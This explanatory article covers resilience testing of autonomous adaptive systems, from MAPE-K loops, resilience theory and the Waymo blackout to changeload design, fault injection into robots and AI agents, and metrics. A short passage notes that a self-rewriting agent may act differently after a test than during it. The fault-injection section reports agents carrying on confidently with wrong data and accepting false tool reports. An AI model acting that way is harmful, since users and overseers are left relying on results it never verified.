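# Using complexity science to test the resilience of autonomous adaptive systems and to judge the metrics

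## Autonomous adaptive systems and the ideas taken from complexity science

An autonomous adaptive system is a machine, a program or a group of them that acts without step-by-step human direction and changes its own behaviour in response to what happens. Examples include robot teams, self-driving fleets, server software that retunes itself and groups of AI agents. To test such a system's resilience, engineers cause or simulate disruptions, then measure what the system loses and how it recovers. Much of the vocabulary for these tests comes from complexity science, which studies systems whose overall behaviour arises from many interacting parts and is hard to infer from the parts alone.

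### How a fleet adapts

*Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026) describes mobile robots in the European project RoboSAPIENS. A global planner chooses routes on a predefined map, and a local planner keeps adjusting each robot's path around moving obstacles. A similar fleet might make deliveries in a large building. If a shelf collapses across a corridor there, the collapse is a disturbance, meaning any change inside or outside the system that threatens its function. A dying battery or a forged instruction from an intruder would also be a disturbance.

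The standard account of what happens next is a loop that Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, drew up at IBM for computer systems that were becoming too tangled for human administrators. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*, still build on it. In the fleet it would run like this:

1. Monitor: the software collects the robots' positions and notices that three have stopped in the same corridor.
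2. Analyse: it compares the delivery rate with the target, finds a shortfall, and weighs the options for changing something.
3. Plan: it takes the best option, say a detour through the loading bay, and works out the new routes.
4. Execute: it sends the routes to the robots.

All four steps draw on shared knowledge, such as the map and the delivery targets, which is why engineers call the loop MAPE-K. Li and colleagues separate the managed system (the robots that make deliveries) from the managing system (the loop that changes how the robots deliver). Either system can fail while the other works. For example, robots in working order will queue at a blocked corridor if the map is out of date.

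RoboSAPIENS adds a step called Legitimate, which checks a planned adaptation against safety requirements before the robots carry it out. Some designs run more than one loop. *Robust, Observable, and Evolvable Agentic Systems Engineering* (2025) describes Fairy, an AI agent that operates apps. Fairy has a fast loop for the current task and a slow loop that rewrites its long-term memory afterwards. An agent whose memory changes this way may behave differently after passing a test than it did during the test.

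Suppose the fleet normally makes 300 deliveries an hour. If one robot dies and spare capacity holds the rate at 300, the fleet has shown robustness: it kept up its function under disturbance without reorganising. If the fallen shelf cuts the rate to 220 and new routes bring it back to 290, the fleet has used its adaptability, the ability to change behaviour or structure so as to keep or regain a function when conditions change. Resilience is the wider ability to withstand disturbance, recover from it and adapt to it. (Antifragility, getting better at handling disturbances through having met them, asks for more again.)

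### Emergence, and a blackout in San Francisco

Emergence is behaviour that appears in a whole system but in none of its parts alone. One example occurred on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and, occasionally, to ask remote human staff for a confirmation check. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests for checks spiked, responses were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. City officials later cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

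A little arithmetic shows how the trouble can be invisible in any one car. Let *n* cars each meet *r* dark signals an hour and ask for confirmation at a fraction *p* of them. The remote staff then receive *n* × *r* × *p* requests an hour, and if they can answer *c*, a backlog grows whenever

*n* × *r* × *p* > *c*.

As an invented example, let *r* = 6, *p* = 0.05 and *c* = 200. A hundred cars send 30 requests an hour, which is well within the capacity of 200. With eight hundred cars, the total rises to 240 and the queue grows by 40 every hour. Testing a single car can give a very precise value for *p*, but it can't show how the queue will behave.

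Feedback may also have added to the delays. Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, remarks in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may mean freeing particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each vehicle as independent. Smith also suspects, while calling it speculation, that poor handling of the queue could make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would produce.

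### Where authors disagree about resilience

The definitions above are one choice among several. Schweitzer, Andres and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling social resilience*, treat resilience as a combination of robustness and adaptivity, and complain that engineers often use "resilient" to mean merely robust. Their example is a "resilient reactor" whose tank withstands high pressure but which cannot recover once the tank has exploded. *System Resilience*, an article in the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, uses a broader definition that includes avoiding adversity altogether, so a fleet that stays in its depot during a storm would count as showing resilience.

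A recovery time means very little until the tester has said whether the system includes the people who repair it. Schweitzer and colleagues point out that infrastructure does not rebuild itself, and that if outside repair counted, every bridge rebuilt after a collapse would be resilient. During the blackout, Waymo's staff paused the service, had the cars pull over and brought them back to depots in waves; the service resumed a day later, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). The cars did not recover on their own, but the company, with its cars, staff and depots, recovered in a day.

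### Holling's two kinds of resilience

An older disagreement concerns what state a system should return to when it recovers. The ecologist C. S. Holling had argued since 1973 that the word "resilience" was being used for two different properties. *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996) explains both to engineers.

Engineering resilience assumes one steady state worth having, and measures how strongly a system resists being pushed away from it and how fast it returns. In the simplest model a small deviation *x* shrinks over time as

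*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ e^(−λ*t*),

so that a larger λ means a faster return, and 1/λ is the characteristic return time. Ecological resilience assumes that there may be several stable states, and measures how much disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts to another one, where different processes control its behaviour. Holling's picture is a ball in a landscape. Engineering resilience concerns how quickly the ball rolls back to the bottom of its valley, and ecological resilience how hard a push it takes to send it over the rim. (The valley is a basin of attraction, the set of states from which the system returns to a given stable condition.) A quick return from small pushes does not settle how far away the rim is.

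For the delivery fleet, the second stable state could be gridlock. The fleet might recover from any single blocked corridor within a minute, but if four closed at once, the robots might block one another and stay stuck even after the corridors were cleared. Its engineering resilience would still be excellent in any test that closed one corridor at a time.

Holling claimed that people can damage ecological resilience by pursuing engineering resilience. Wild herds once grazed African grasslands in intense bursts, which kept a balance between drought-resistant grasses and more productive but drought-sensitive ones. Ranchers replaced the bursts with steady, moderate grazing. The productive grasses took over and yields rose in the short term, but the land lost its protection against drought, which could then suddenly turn it into woody shrub. Holling also compared the ranges of internal temperature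 that animals can survive. The range is about 40 degrees Celsius for land animals that do not regulate their temperature, 30 for aquatic animals that do not, and 20 for birds and mammals, which regulate it tightly.

It is unclear how far this applies to machines. Holling acknowledged that birds and mammals have flourished with their narrow range, so tight control need not lead to collapse. In his account, a system alters its own possible states as it develops, so a disturbance that was harmless last year may not be harmless this year. This matters to testers because adaptive software that keeps tuning itself for ordinary conditions could plausibly change in the same way.

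Even careful authors can confuse resilience with stability. Schweitzer and colleagues attribute to Holling the idea that resilience depends on a system's capacity to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. As Psych Safety's *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* explains, Holling's 1973 definition of *stability* was just that, and he contrasted stability with resilience.

### Woods's four concepts

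David Woods, who studies how people and machines work together, sorted the competing usages into four groups. Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience*, distinguishes:

- rebound, the return to equilibrium after a shock;
- robustness, for which many authors simply use "resilience" as another word;
- graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch when demands exceed what the system was built for, and not to collapse suddenly;
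- sustained adaptability, which belongs to network architectures that keep the ability to adapt to future surprises as conditions evolve.

Improving one kind of resilience can harm another, and a single resilience score would hide this trade-off. Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of composite power poles, which are more robust than wooden ones but cost more and make rebound harder.

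Graceful extensibility is the least familiar of the four and the one Woods emphasizes most. Its opposite is brittleness, a rapid collapse of performance when events push a system past its boundaries. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) relates both to saturation, the point at which current demands have used up a system's capacity to respond. The practical quantity is the margin, which is the remaining capacity compared with what ongoing and upcoming events will need.

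Waymo's experience in the San Francisco blackout fits the description closely. According to testimony reported by The Voice of San Francisco, the cars had little trouble early in the blackout, when they treated dark intersections as four-way stops, and requests for remote help overloaded the system only as the outage continued. The blackout also resembles two of the ways Woods says adaptive systems break down. Each car's caution made sense locally but harmed traffic as a whole, and the confirmation rule dated from early deployment, when the fleet was smaller. Waymo says the rule had worked in smaller outages. One reservation is that Woods's evidence comes from studies of people adapting to surprises, for instance in hospital emergency rooms. In San Francisco, too, it was people who adapted to the surprise, by deciding to take the cars off the road.

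### The case against testing in isolation

Punzo, Tewari and colleagues (2020) conclude from failures of this sort, in *Engineering Resilient Complex Systems*, that testing in isolation no longer works for modern engineered systems. They use the term to mean stressing a system with a restricted set of predetermined inputs, in conditions specific to that system. One reason they give is that modern systems sit inside other systems and depend on them in ways that designers struggle to account for. Another is that the systems keep changing after the test, as operators add new technology to old, the surroundings shift, and each generation brings new failure modes.

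Their example of a dam illustrates the point about boundaries well. In January 2011, days of rain and inflow from other reservoirs filled the Wivenhoe dam in the Brisbane river catchment. By the time the operators had to release water to protect the structure, the surrounding waterways were already full, and the release led to a catastrophic flood. According to this account, the operators had followed their procedures without fault. The dam held, so it would presumably have passed a structural test.

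Punzo and colleagues also claim that if a system has not yet lost performance, "its resilience can hardly be quantified". They therefore recommend treating resilience as continuous learning, which they draw as a wheel with five phases: long before a disruptive event, before, during, after and long after. Long before the event, operators monitor the system and hold resources in reserve. Just before it, they try to spot the threat early. During the event, the system contains the damage, changing its goals if necessary, and afterwards it restores service. Lessons learned long after the event inform preparation for the next one.

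The claim about isolation is the stronger of the two. Kephart and Chess had already warned in 2003 that it would be "virtually impossible" to build test systems with the size and complexity of realistic ones, and suggested trying out new elements in live use, alongside trusted ones doing similar work. The blackout also supports the claim. Still, this is an argument against narrow tests more than against testing in general. A simulation that included the whole fleet, the streets and the remote staff would have had a fair chance of exposing the queue.

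The claim that resilience can hardly be quantified in advance is easier to dispute. Schweitzer and colleagues calculate robustness and adaptivity at any moment from records of who interacts with whom, without waiting for a breakdown. Their method is for teams and other social groups, though, and only a shock can show whether a number calculated beforehand predicted anything. Woods's margin can also be measured in advance, at least where the limiting resource is as easy to count as remote staff. Engineers can also cause small losses on purpose, as some operators of large digital services do when they inject faults into running systems. Punzo and colleagues could answer that Waymo's fleet had already come through smaller outages successfully, with no sign of what would happen in December.

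### Metaphor or method

A sceptic will ask whether any of this needed complexity science. The forum post *On Complexity Science* and the comments beneath it express this doubt most directly, though informally. The post mocks the field for running toy simulations and then making sweeping claims, usually that something is hard to predict. One commenter finds some of the questions interesting but the answers and methods nearly empty. Others defend the field, including one who reports repeatedly making progress by representing a problem as a network.

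The complaint is stronger when complexity science is compared with older disciplines. Reliability engineers list the possible faults of each component, trace the consequences through the subsystems and rank them. Control theorists can state conditions under which a system will return to its set point. The resilience wheel offers phases and aims but no quantity to measure, and Holling's valleys are only a picture until someone defines the axes. A sceptic could also point out that the inequality for the backlog in the blackout is elementary queueing arithmetic, which any capacity planner might have done. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

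The best reply begins by conceding something. Wiesner and Ladyman (2020), in *Measuring complexity*, accept that no single number measures complexity, and that some classic measures of it were thought experiments, of no practical use on real systems. What they defend is narrower. "Complexity" is a collection of features, among them feedback, disorder, robustness and adaptive behaviour, and researchers can quantify these or their effects one at a time. Feedback is a good test of the claim, because Wiesner and Ladyman admit that no direct measure of it exists. Researchers build it into a model and check whether the model reproduces what they observe. For prey *x* and predators *y*, the classic equations are

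d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* − *Bxy*  
d*y*/d*t* = −*Cy* + *Dxy*.

*A* and *C* set how fast each population grows or declines by itself, while *B* and *D* set the effect of predation. If *B* or *D* is zero, the feedback disappears, along with the cycles it can produce. "Feedback" here means a term in an equation, which can be tested against data. A model of stalled robotaxis could include a similar term for the cars that each stopped car blocks, which the simple queueing formula lacks.

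Kephart and Chess give another reason to doubt that the older methods are enough. When many elements adapt at once, each one's environment consists largely of others that are also changing. Standard theories of learning assume a fairly stable environment, and optimisation methods that make the same assumption have failed badly in such settings. They asked researchers in nonlinear dynamics and complexity for new theories of emergence and robustness. They were not quite neutral, since Kephart ran an IBM group on agents and emergent phenomena. They also expected a good deal from extending control theory to many interacting controllers. The camps are not completely separate. Sharkey (2020) reviews how resilience theory and network optimisation, which has well-developed mathematics, have influenced each other and could strengthen each other in future.

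Punzo and colleagues write that fully validating their framework would require comparing systems that use it with systems that do not, which they call difficult and leave outside the scope of their article. A smaller comparison would still be informative. A queueing analyst and a complexity modeller could use the same records from a minor outage to predict how large a blackout the fleet can take before its cars start blocking one another. Simulating a blackout in a city would then test their predictions.

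## Choosing the disturbances for a test

A blackout is only one of many things that could go wrong for a fleet, and the result of a resilience test depends heavily on which of them the tester picks. Engineers call the representative set of changes applied to a system in such a test a changeload, after "workload", the set of jobs that an ordinary benchmark gives a computer. *Changeloads* (2012) argues that the changeload now matters as much as the workload, because benchmarks designed for unchanging systems have become less and less representative of real conditions.

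### Building a changeload

The usual method comes from risk management, where a project team lists the risks that could make the project fail and ranks them. Almeida and Vieira (2012), in *Changeloads for Resilience Benchmarking of Self-Adaptive Systems*, adapted it to running software. For the delivery robots described earlier, the tester would start with a base scenario that includes a typical workload (300 deliveries an hour), typical conditions (every corridor open) and the goals the fleet should meet. Nothing goes wrong in this scenario, so it serves as the baseline.

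The next step is to list possible changes in the system, such as a dead battery, and in its environment, such as a blocked corridor. Hernandez (2014), in *A Method to Reduce the Cost of Resilience Benchmarking of Self-Adaptive Systems*, explains that each change also needs an amount, a starting time and a duration, because the same change can have different effects at different moments. For example, a test might specify that corridor B closes ten minutes into the run and reopens twenty minutes later.

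The list of possible disturbances can grow too long to test. Cámara, de Lemos and colleagues (2013), in *Architecture-based resilience evaluation for self-adaptive systems*, shorten it with a grid of four levels of probability and four of impact, where each cell gives a rating from "negligible" to "mandatory". Their examples come from a website that switches on extra servers when it is busy. They judged a crash in the server being switched on to have low probability but critical impact, which gives it a medium rating, and they kept it. They left out a crash in another server at that moment because they judged its probability to be very low and its impact marginal.

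These ratings are mostly expert judgement, since field data on such changes are rarely available. The cut-off is also a matter of judgement. At one point Cámara and colleagues suggest keeping only changes rated high or above, which would have excluded the crash they kept.

For changes in the environment they propose a more quantitative filter. The tester applies each candidate alone and measures how close it brings the system to the trouble that should trigger adaptation:

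score = smallest distance from trouble after the change ÷ distance before it.

A score near 0 means that the change pushes the system most of the way, and a score near 1 means that it has little effect. In their illustration, a delay on one network link scores 0.4 and a delay on another scores 0.7, so a cut-off of 0.5 keeps only the first. In the experiment, they dropped network delay because it could not trigger adaptation. The website measured response time at the point where requests entered it, which left out the time a page took to reach the reader. Dropping network delay was sensible for comparing adaptation strategies, but it means that a changeload can omit disturbances that the system's sensors don't detect.

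In each test run, the system settles into normal operation, and the tester then worsens the environment until the system starts adapting. During adaptation, the tester injects a change into the system itself, such as a crash, and keeps recording for a while after adaptation has finished. Comparing this run with a separate one without the injected change shows the effect of that change.

### A news site under pressure

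The website in these examples is Znn.com, a testbed that reproduces the infrastructure of a news site, with four servers behind a load balancer. An external controller called Rainbow, which runs a MAPE-K-style loop, can switch on servers or cut pages down to plain text. Cámara and colleagues compared three strategies for Rainbow. The simple one switches on a server and then cuts content everywhere. The "smarter" one adds up to two servers, depending on how many readers are waiting too long, before it cuts content. The "sophisticated" one adds two servers at once and then cuts content in proportion to the number of slow connections.

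The testers sent six requests a minute for one minute, raised the rate sharply for five minutes and held the peak for another five. They measured the probability that the system would return to normal operation within a deadline, in this case that response time would fall below one second within ten seconds. They estimated each probability from 30 runs.

| Disturbance on top of the surge in requests | Simple | Smarter | Sophisticated |
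|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Crash in the server being switched on | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Extra load on the server being switched on | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Extra load on a different server meanwhile | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Bug that prevents content cuts | 0.16 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Extra load on a server whose content is being cut | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Extra load on a different server meanwhile | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

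Oddly, a crash nearly doubled the smarter strategy's chance of success, from 0.33 to 0.62. Cámara and colleagues explain that Rainbow picks its next action during the run, so an added disturbance can trigger more countermeasures. A tester therefore can't assume that a system that copes with a severe disturbance will also cope with a milder one.

The ranking of the strategies also depends on the changeload. If the six disturbances count equally, the averages are 0.45 for the simple strategy, 0.44 for the smarter one and 0.50 for the sophisticated one. If only the two disturbances that hit the server being switched on count, the simple strategy is well ahead, with an average of 0.71 against 0.52 and 0.45 for the other two. The written summary of the results slightly overstates the simple strategy's resilience by describing it as resilient to increases in load, although its probability fell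 from 0.70 to 0.37 when the load landed on a different server.

A second measure also required running costs to stay below two dollars an hour until response time recovered. The added requirement changed most of the figures little or not at all.

### A deadline written as a formula

Cámara, Correia and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Resilience Evaluation of an Architecture-based Self-Adaptive Software System*, applied the method to DCAS, an industrial product made by Critical Software that collects readings from devices in renewable-energy plants. Processes called pollers request data from the devices and wait for the answers, so slow devices keep them occupied. DCAS can respond by polling the slow devices less often or by starting more pollers, which uses more computing power.

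The requirement for recovery is a formula in a logic for statements about probability and time. With shorter names for its two conditions, it reads

P≥1 [ G ( *slow* ⇒ P≥0.9 ( F≤100 *normal* ) ) ].

The formula requires that whenever DCAS's performance drops below the minimum, there is at least a 90% chance of restoring it at acceptable cost within 100 seconds. *Slow* means that DCAS is storing fewer readings per second than the acceptable minimum. *Normal* means that it is not slow and that the number of pollers, the formula's measure of cost, is below a set maximum. F≤100 *normal* means that the system reaches normal operation within 100 seconds, and P≥0.9 requires the probability of this to be at least 0.9. The arrow applies this requirement only to slow states, G extends it to every moment of a run, and P≥1 requires the whole rule to hold with probability 1.

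To check such a rule, the testers turn their recordings into a simple model. They note the state of the system every second (its performance and its number of pollers, rounded) and count how often each state follows each other state. If the system was in state *s* 50 times and moved to state *s*′ on 10 of them, the model gives that move a probability of 0.2. A program called a model checker then works out the total probability of all the paths that reach normal operation in time. As a much simplified example, suppose a slow system has the same chance *q* of recovering in every second. Its chance of recovering within 100 seconds is

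1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰,

which is 0.87 for *q* = 0.02, a failure, and just over 0.90 for *q* = 0.023, a pass.

The formula has a loophole because F requires only that the system return to normal operation, not that it stay there. A system could keep recovering for a second and then degrading again indefinitely without violating the formula, since each degradation starts a new 100-second limit.

### Adaptation inside the code or outside it

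The 2014 study compared two versions of DCAS. The original had adaptation logic scattered through its code, while in the other version Rainbow made the same kinds of adjustment from outside the program. Both versions polled each of 100 simulated devices for data once a second. Each 40-minute run had ten minutes of normal activity, ten of disturbance and twenty more of normal activity.

Two scenarios disturbed only the environment, by delaying the answers of a quarter of the devices by 2 seconds or by 30, which amounts to a device failure. Eleven more combined the 2-second delay with a fault in DCAS itself. No field data existed, so experts helped to rate the faults. With 13 scenarios, two versions and 30 runs of each, the study took 780 runs. For five of the scenarios, Cámara and colleagues report these results, with the original version first and Rainbow second:

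| Disturbance | Chance of restored performance by 100 s | Recovery time | Share of time with acceptable performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow devices only | 7% / 90% | 243 s / 80 s | 19% / 84% |
| plus crash of the component that requests data | 7% / 77% | 315 s / 72 s | 15% / 83% |
| plus crash of the component that stores data | 0% / 93% | 357 s / 54 s | 11% / 86% |
| plus loss of the ability to remove pollers | 0% / 92% | 362 s / 88 s | 15% / 45% |
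| plus database crash | 0% / 0% | never / never | 0% / 0% |

Rainbow was much faster in seven of the 13 scenarios, and neither version recovered in the other six. The fourth row suggests that the loophole in the formula matters in practice. Rainbow had a 92% chance of recovering within 100 seconds, yet performance was acceptable only 45% of the time. That is hard to explain unless performance often fell back below the minimum after recovering.

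The database crash shows how adaptation can waste resources. Because no data was reaching the database, Rainbow treated this as poor performance and kept its extra pollers running, though no number of pollers could have helped. The original version, which monitored only its request queues, removed most of its extra pollers.

The reason Rainbow did better is less clear. It ran outside the program, so a crash in DCAS could not stop the adaptation logic. But it also measured performance directly at the database, while the original estimated it from queue lengths, and it coordinated the two remedies in a single loop. Cámara and colleagues argue that these differences do not undermine the comparison, because better information is part of what such a controller offers. That seems a fair defence of Rainbow as a package. A third version, with the logic still in the code but with access to the database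 measurements, would have shown how much the location of the logic mattered.

Rainbow also had a machine to itself, and the study left out faults in the controller, which Cámara, de Lemos and colleagues treat separately in *Robustness-Driven Resilience Evaluation of Self-Adaptive Software Systems*. The results come from one product and one controller. Rainbow's 90% in the first row exactly equals the threshold in the example formula, even before cost is considered, so 30 runs can hardly show whether the true value is above or below it.

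### Injecting faults into robots and AI agents

More recent work mostly uses the term "fault injection" for causing a fault on purpose at a chosen point. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) gives the main reason for doing this, which is that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the practice of injecting failures into live services to Netflix's "Simian Army" and applies the practice to AI agents.

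A common way to disturb a robot is to put a small program between a sensor and the software that reads it. In *ROS Help Desk* (2025), such a program corrupts, drops or delays messages from a camera or a laser scanner, with adjustable size and frequency, and a script kills whole software components. For AI agents, the natural place to interfere is between the agent and its tools. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) record an agent's run with its real tools, then run it again with one of 12 kinds of fault inserted, such as a timeout or a value that is a week out of date. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Most failures were silent, with the agent carrying on confidently with wrong data. Some of the faults in *BT-Agent* (2026) test for this weakness by sending a robot's controlling agent false reports that the robot has arrived or pressed a button.

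Runs without the fault are as important here as they were for DCAS, because without them a tester could blame the fault for failures that happen anyway. In *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026), agents filed incident reports in a working installation of GitLab, a platform for software projects. With no fault, the older model GPT-4.1 met every requirement in only 17 of 32 runs, mostly because it skipped required checks.

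Fault injection can also reveal harm done by a remedy. Gupta mainly tested whether advice on recovery helps an agent after a tool has failed. For GPT-4o mini, another older model, detailed advice lowered the success rate by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral reminder. In all 20 runs where only the advised agent failed, it had hit a temporary limit on requests and given up, although its tools were still available. In a separate experiment, the newer GPT-6.1 Sol lost 7.9 points, and every loss occurred during a burst of server errors.

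A second, simpler system can also serve as a control. *Alpha* (2026) tested a robot arm run by a language model in 150 episodes alongside a scripted controller. Slipping actuators, outdated perception and objects out of reach caused both to fail at the same rates. Their failure rates differed only where commands had to fit a data format, so only those failures can be attributed to the language model.

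An adaptive system's own behaviour partly determines what a fault tests, a complication that fault injection into ordinary hardware mostly avoids. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with customer-service agents. In one fault, a tool reports that it has changed a flight reservation when it has not, which an agent can discover by looking up the reservation. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the true record before relying on the report in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw it in its 30 runs. The fault therefore tested whether Luna would heed contrary evidence, but only whether DeepSeek would look for it.

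Across five models, the agent accepted the false report in 101 of 141 runs (72%). In 17 of these it had already seen the true record, in 27 it saw the record afterwards, and in 57 it never did. The overall rate doesn't distinguish these cases. Small details of the set-up also matter. When He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the reservation, acceptance in a matched set of runs rose from 76 of 115 to all 115.

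### Letting software search for trouble

A tester can let a program search for disturbances instead of listing them by hand. *SimFusion* (2026) does this for automated driving, using a method modelled on evolution. It generates a first batch of scenarios, each a set of numbers such as the car's speed and the distance to a pedestrian. A simulator runs them and scores how critical each one is. The program favours high-scoring scenarios as parents, mixes their numbers to make new scenarios, alters a few at random and runs the new batch. Over many rounds, the batch drifts towards situations that the car cannot handle. To reduce computation, a trained predictor selects which simulator runs each scenario.

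*From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) first searches for the scenario with the most traffic conflicts, then varies those conflicts until one becomes a collision. *Dynasto* (2026) combines evolutionary search over starting conditions with other road users that learn to cause failures, aiming to find many varied, plausible failures. Language models can now run the whole cycle of testing and repair for some software. The system in *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025) planned and ran fault experiments on a small web service and repaired the weaknesses they exposed, which cost $0.21 and took 11 minutes. The same process cost $0.84 and took 25 minutes on a larger demonstration shop.

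A search of this kind is good at finding failures, but it can't be used to estimate how often they happen because it deliberately over-samples the worst cases. It is also limited to scenarios that its designers' parameters can describe. *SPHINX* (2026) makes this criticism of failure search generally, and *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) adds that users usually choose the parameters themselves instead of taking them from crash records. For example, if the parameters describe cars and pedestrians but not traffic lights, the search can't find failures caused by a blackout that turns the lights off.

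### Where the method breaks

Cámara and colleagues conceded in 2013 that the number of possible changes is "virtually unbounded", so every changeload is a sample. No complete list of changes exists, so nobody can draw that sample at random. Designers choose from the changes they can imagine, then use the grid of probability and impact to remove whatever looks unlikely or harmless. Waymo's robotaxis had come through smaller outages before the San Francisco blackout, so an engineer could reasonably have rated a large outage as unlikely and marginal in impact. Designers using the grid would then have left it out of the test.

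More systematic methods help only partly. Hernandez starts from the system's goals, traces the actions and assumptions each goal depends on, and looks for anything that could obstruct them. On Znn.com, this cut the benchmark's cost by about 80% compared with Almeida and Vieira's method. The method removes wasted tests very effectively, but it still misses assumptions that nobody has noticed making.

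Ranking disturbances by probability fails for deliberate attacks, since an attacker may look for exactly the disturbance that the designers thought too improbable to test. *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) proposes instead measuring the lowest cost at which an attacker can force the system into an undesired state. This measure needs no estimate of likelihood, but someone still has to find the lowest-cost attack.

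The hardest problem in testing autonomous adaptive systems is that their past affects how they respond. Song, Engström and Runeson (2021), in *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems*, point out that the same input can lead to different results after deployment, because the system keeps learning. Cámara and colleagues' method excludes this effect in two ways. The testers restore the system to its original state before each run, and in their model the next state depends only on the present one. Resetting makes the runs comparable. But the agent in *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026), which handles faults in clusters of servers, uses the outcomes of past incidents when it responds to a new one. A reset would erase those outcomes, so the test couldn't show how the agent's response to its tenth incident differs from its response to its first.

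One remedy is to apply two changes in a row without a reset and compare the system's response to the second change with its response to that change alone. This takes far more machine time. The 780 runs of the DCAS study take 520 hours if run one after another. Its 11 internal faults can form 110 ordered pairs, and testing them all in the same way would take 4,400 hours, or about six months. Varying the gap between the two faults would add more. A tester could keep only the pairs in which the first change alters something that the response to the second relies on, but picking those pairs would again depend on expert judgement.

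## Measuring loss and recovery over time

The tester records how the system performs before, during and after a disturbance. Engineers plot one measure of that performance over time and call the result a performance curve. For the delivery robots, the curve would drop when a corridor is blocked and climb again as they take new routes. Most resilience scores reduce this curve to one number, and how they do this can affect which of two systems looks better.

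### The area between two curves

The usual method comes from earthquake engineering. Bruneau, Chang and colleagues (2003), in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities*, measured a community's loss as

loss = ∫ (100 − *Q*(*t*)) d*t*,

where *Q* is the quality of its infrastructure as a percentage of normal, and the integral runs from the earthquake to full recovery. If quality drops at once and recovers in a straight line, the lost area is a triangle, which is why later authors speak of the "resilience triangle".

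If the robots' delivery rate drops 26.7%, from 300 an hour to 220, and climbs steadily back over 30 minutes, the loss is ½ × 26.7 × 30, or about 400 percent-minutes. That amounts to 20 missing deliveries. Four minutes of complete standstill would give the same loss, and so would a 10% slowdown lasting 40 minutes. The difference hardly matters for parcels, but if the robots carry blood samples around a hospital, a standstill could be much worse than a slowdown.

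When recovery is incomplete, the loss this method measures depends on how long the tester keeps recording. In the earlier example, the robots got back only to 290 deliveries an hour, so the gap never closes and the loss keeps growing. Performance also changes for ordinary reasons, such as fewer orders at night. Many later metrics therefore replace the constant 100 with a reference curve, the performance expected without the disturbance, and compare the two curves over a fixed period. In a simulation, the undisturbed baseline run can supply the reference curve. For a live service, someone has to estimate it, perhaps from the same hours on other days.

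### A score for one incident

Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, apply this idea to groups of agents. They define cooperative resilience as a group's ability to anticipate, prepare for, resist, recover from and transform in the face of events that threaten its joint welfare. Let *a* be the time of the incident, *b* the moment of worst performance and *c* the end of the recovery period. In this notation, their score for one variable and one incident is

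*J* = [ *a* + *F* × (*b* − *a*) + *G* × (*c* − *b*) ] ÷ *c*.

*F*, the failure profile, is the area under the performance curve from *a* to *b*, divided by the area under the reference curve over the same period. *G*, the recovery profile, is the same ratio from *b* to *c*. A value of 1 means the system did as well as expected, and a value above 1 means it did better. Time *c* marks when the system should have settled, whether or not it has fully recovered.

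As an example, let the reference performance be 1 throughout. An incident occurs at 10 seconds, performance falls in a straight line to 0.4 by 20 seconds, and then it rises in a straight line to 0.9 by 50 seconds. *F* is the average of 1 and 0.4, which is 0.7, and *G* is the average of 0.4 and 0.9, which is 0.65. The score is

(10 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.65 × 30) ÷ 50 = 0.73.

Now let the same incident happen 100 seconds later, with the same fall and the same recovery. The score becomes

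(110 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.65 × 30) ÷ 150 = 0.91.

The metric depends on when observation begins. The lost area is 13.5 in both cases, but the formula spreads it over 150 seconds instead of 50, so the score rises even though the system behaved no better. With an extra hour of quiet beforehand, the score would exceed 0.99.

The term *a* makes more sense in coastal engineering, where the formula comes from. *Practical Resilience Metrics for Coastal Infrastructure Features* (Ayyub, 2019) sets out the formula for the US Army Corps of Engineers. Storms strike a coast at random, at a rate that engineers can estimate, and not every storm causes damage. How long a levee lasts before it fails therefore partly reflects its strength.

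Ayyub considers the full formula complex and perhaps impractical, and offers simpler ones with a fixed planning horizon. For a sudden drop followed by a straight-line recovery, the score for one failure is

1 − (recovery time × size of drop) ÷ (2 × planning horizon).

A levee system that loses 60% of its performance and takes two years to recover scores 0.988 over a 50-year horizon and 0.94 over a 10-year horizon. Engineers can set the horizon to the average interval between storms, so that the difference in scores reflects a real difference in exposure.

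In a test of software agents, the tester usually decides when the incident happens, so the length of the quiet time beforehand depends mostly on the test script. To correct for this, the tester can give every system the same quiet time or start measuring at the incident. With the second method, the example scores 26.5 ÷ 40, or 0.66, whenever the incident occurs.

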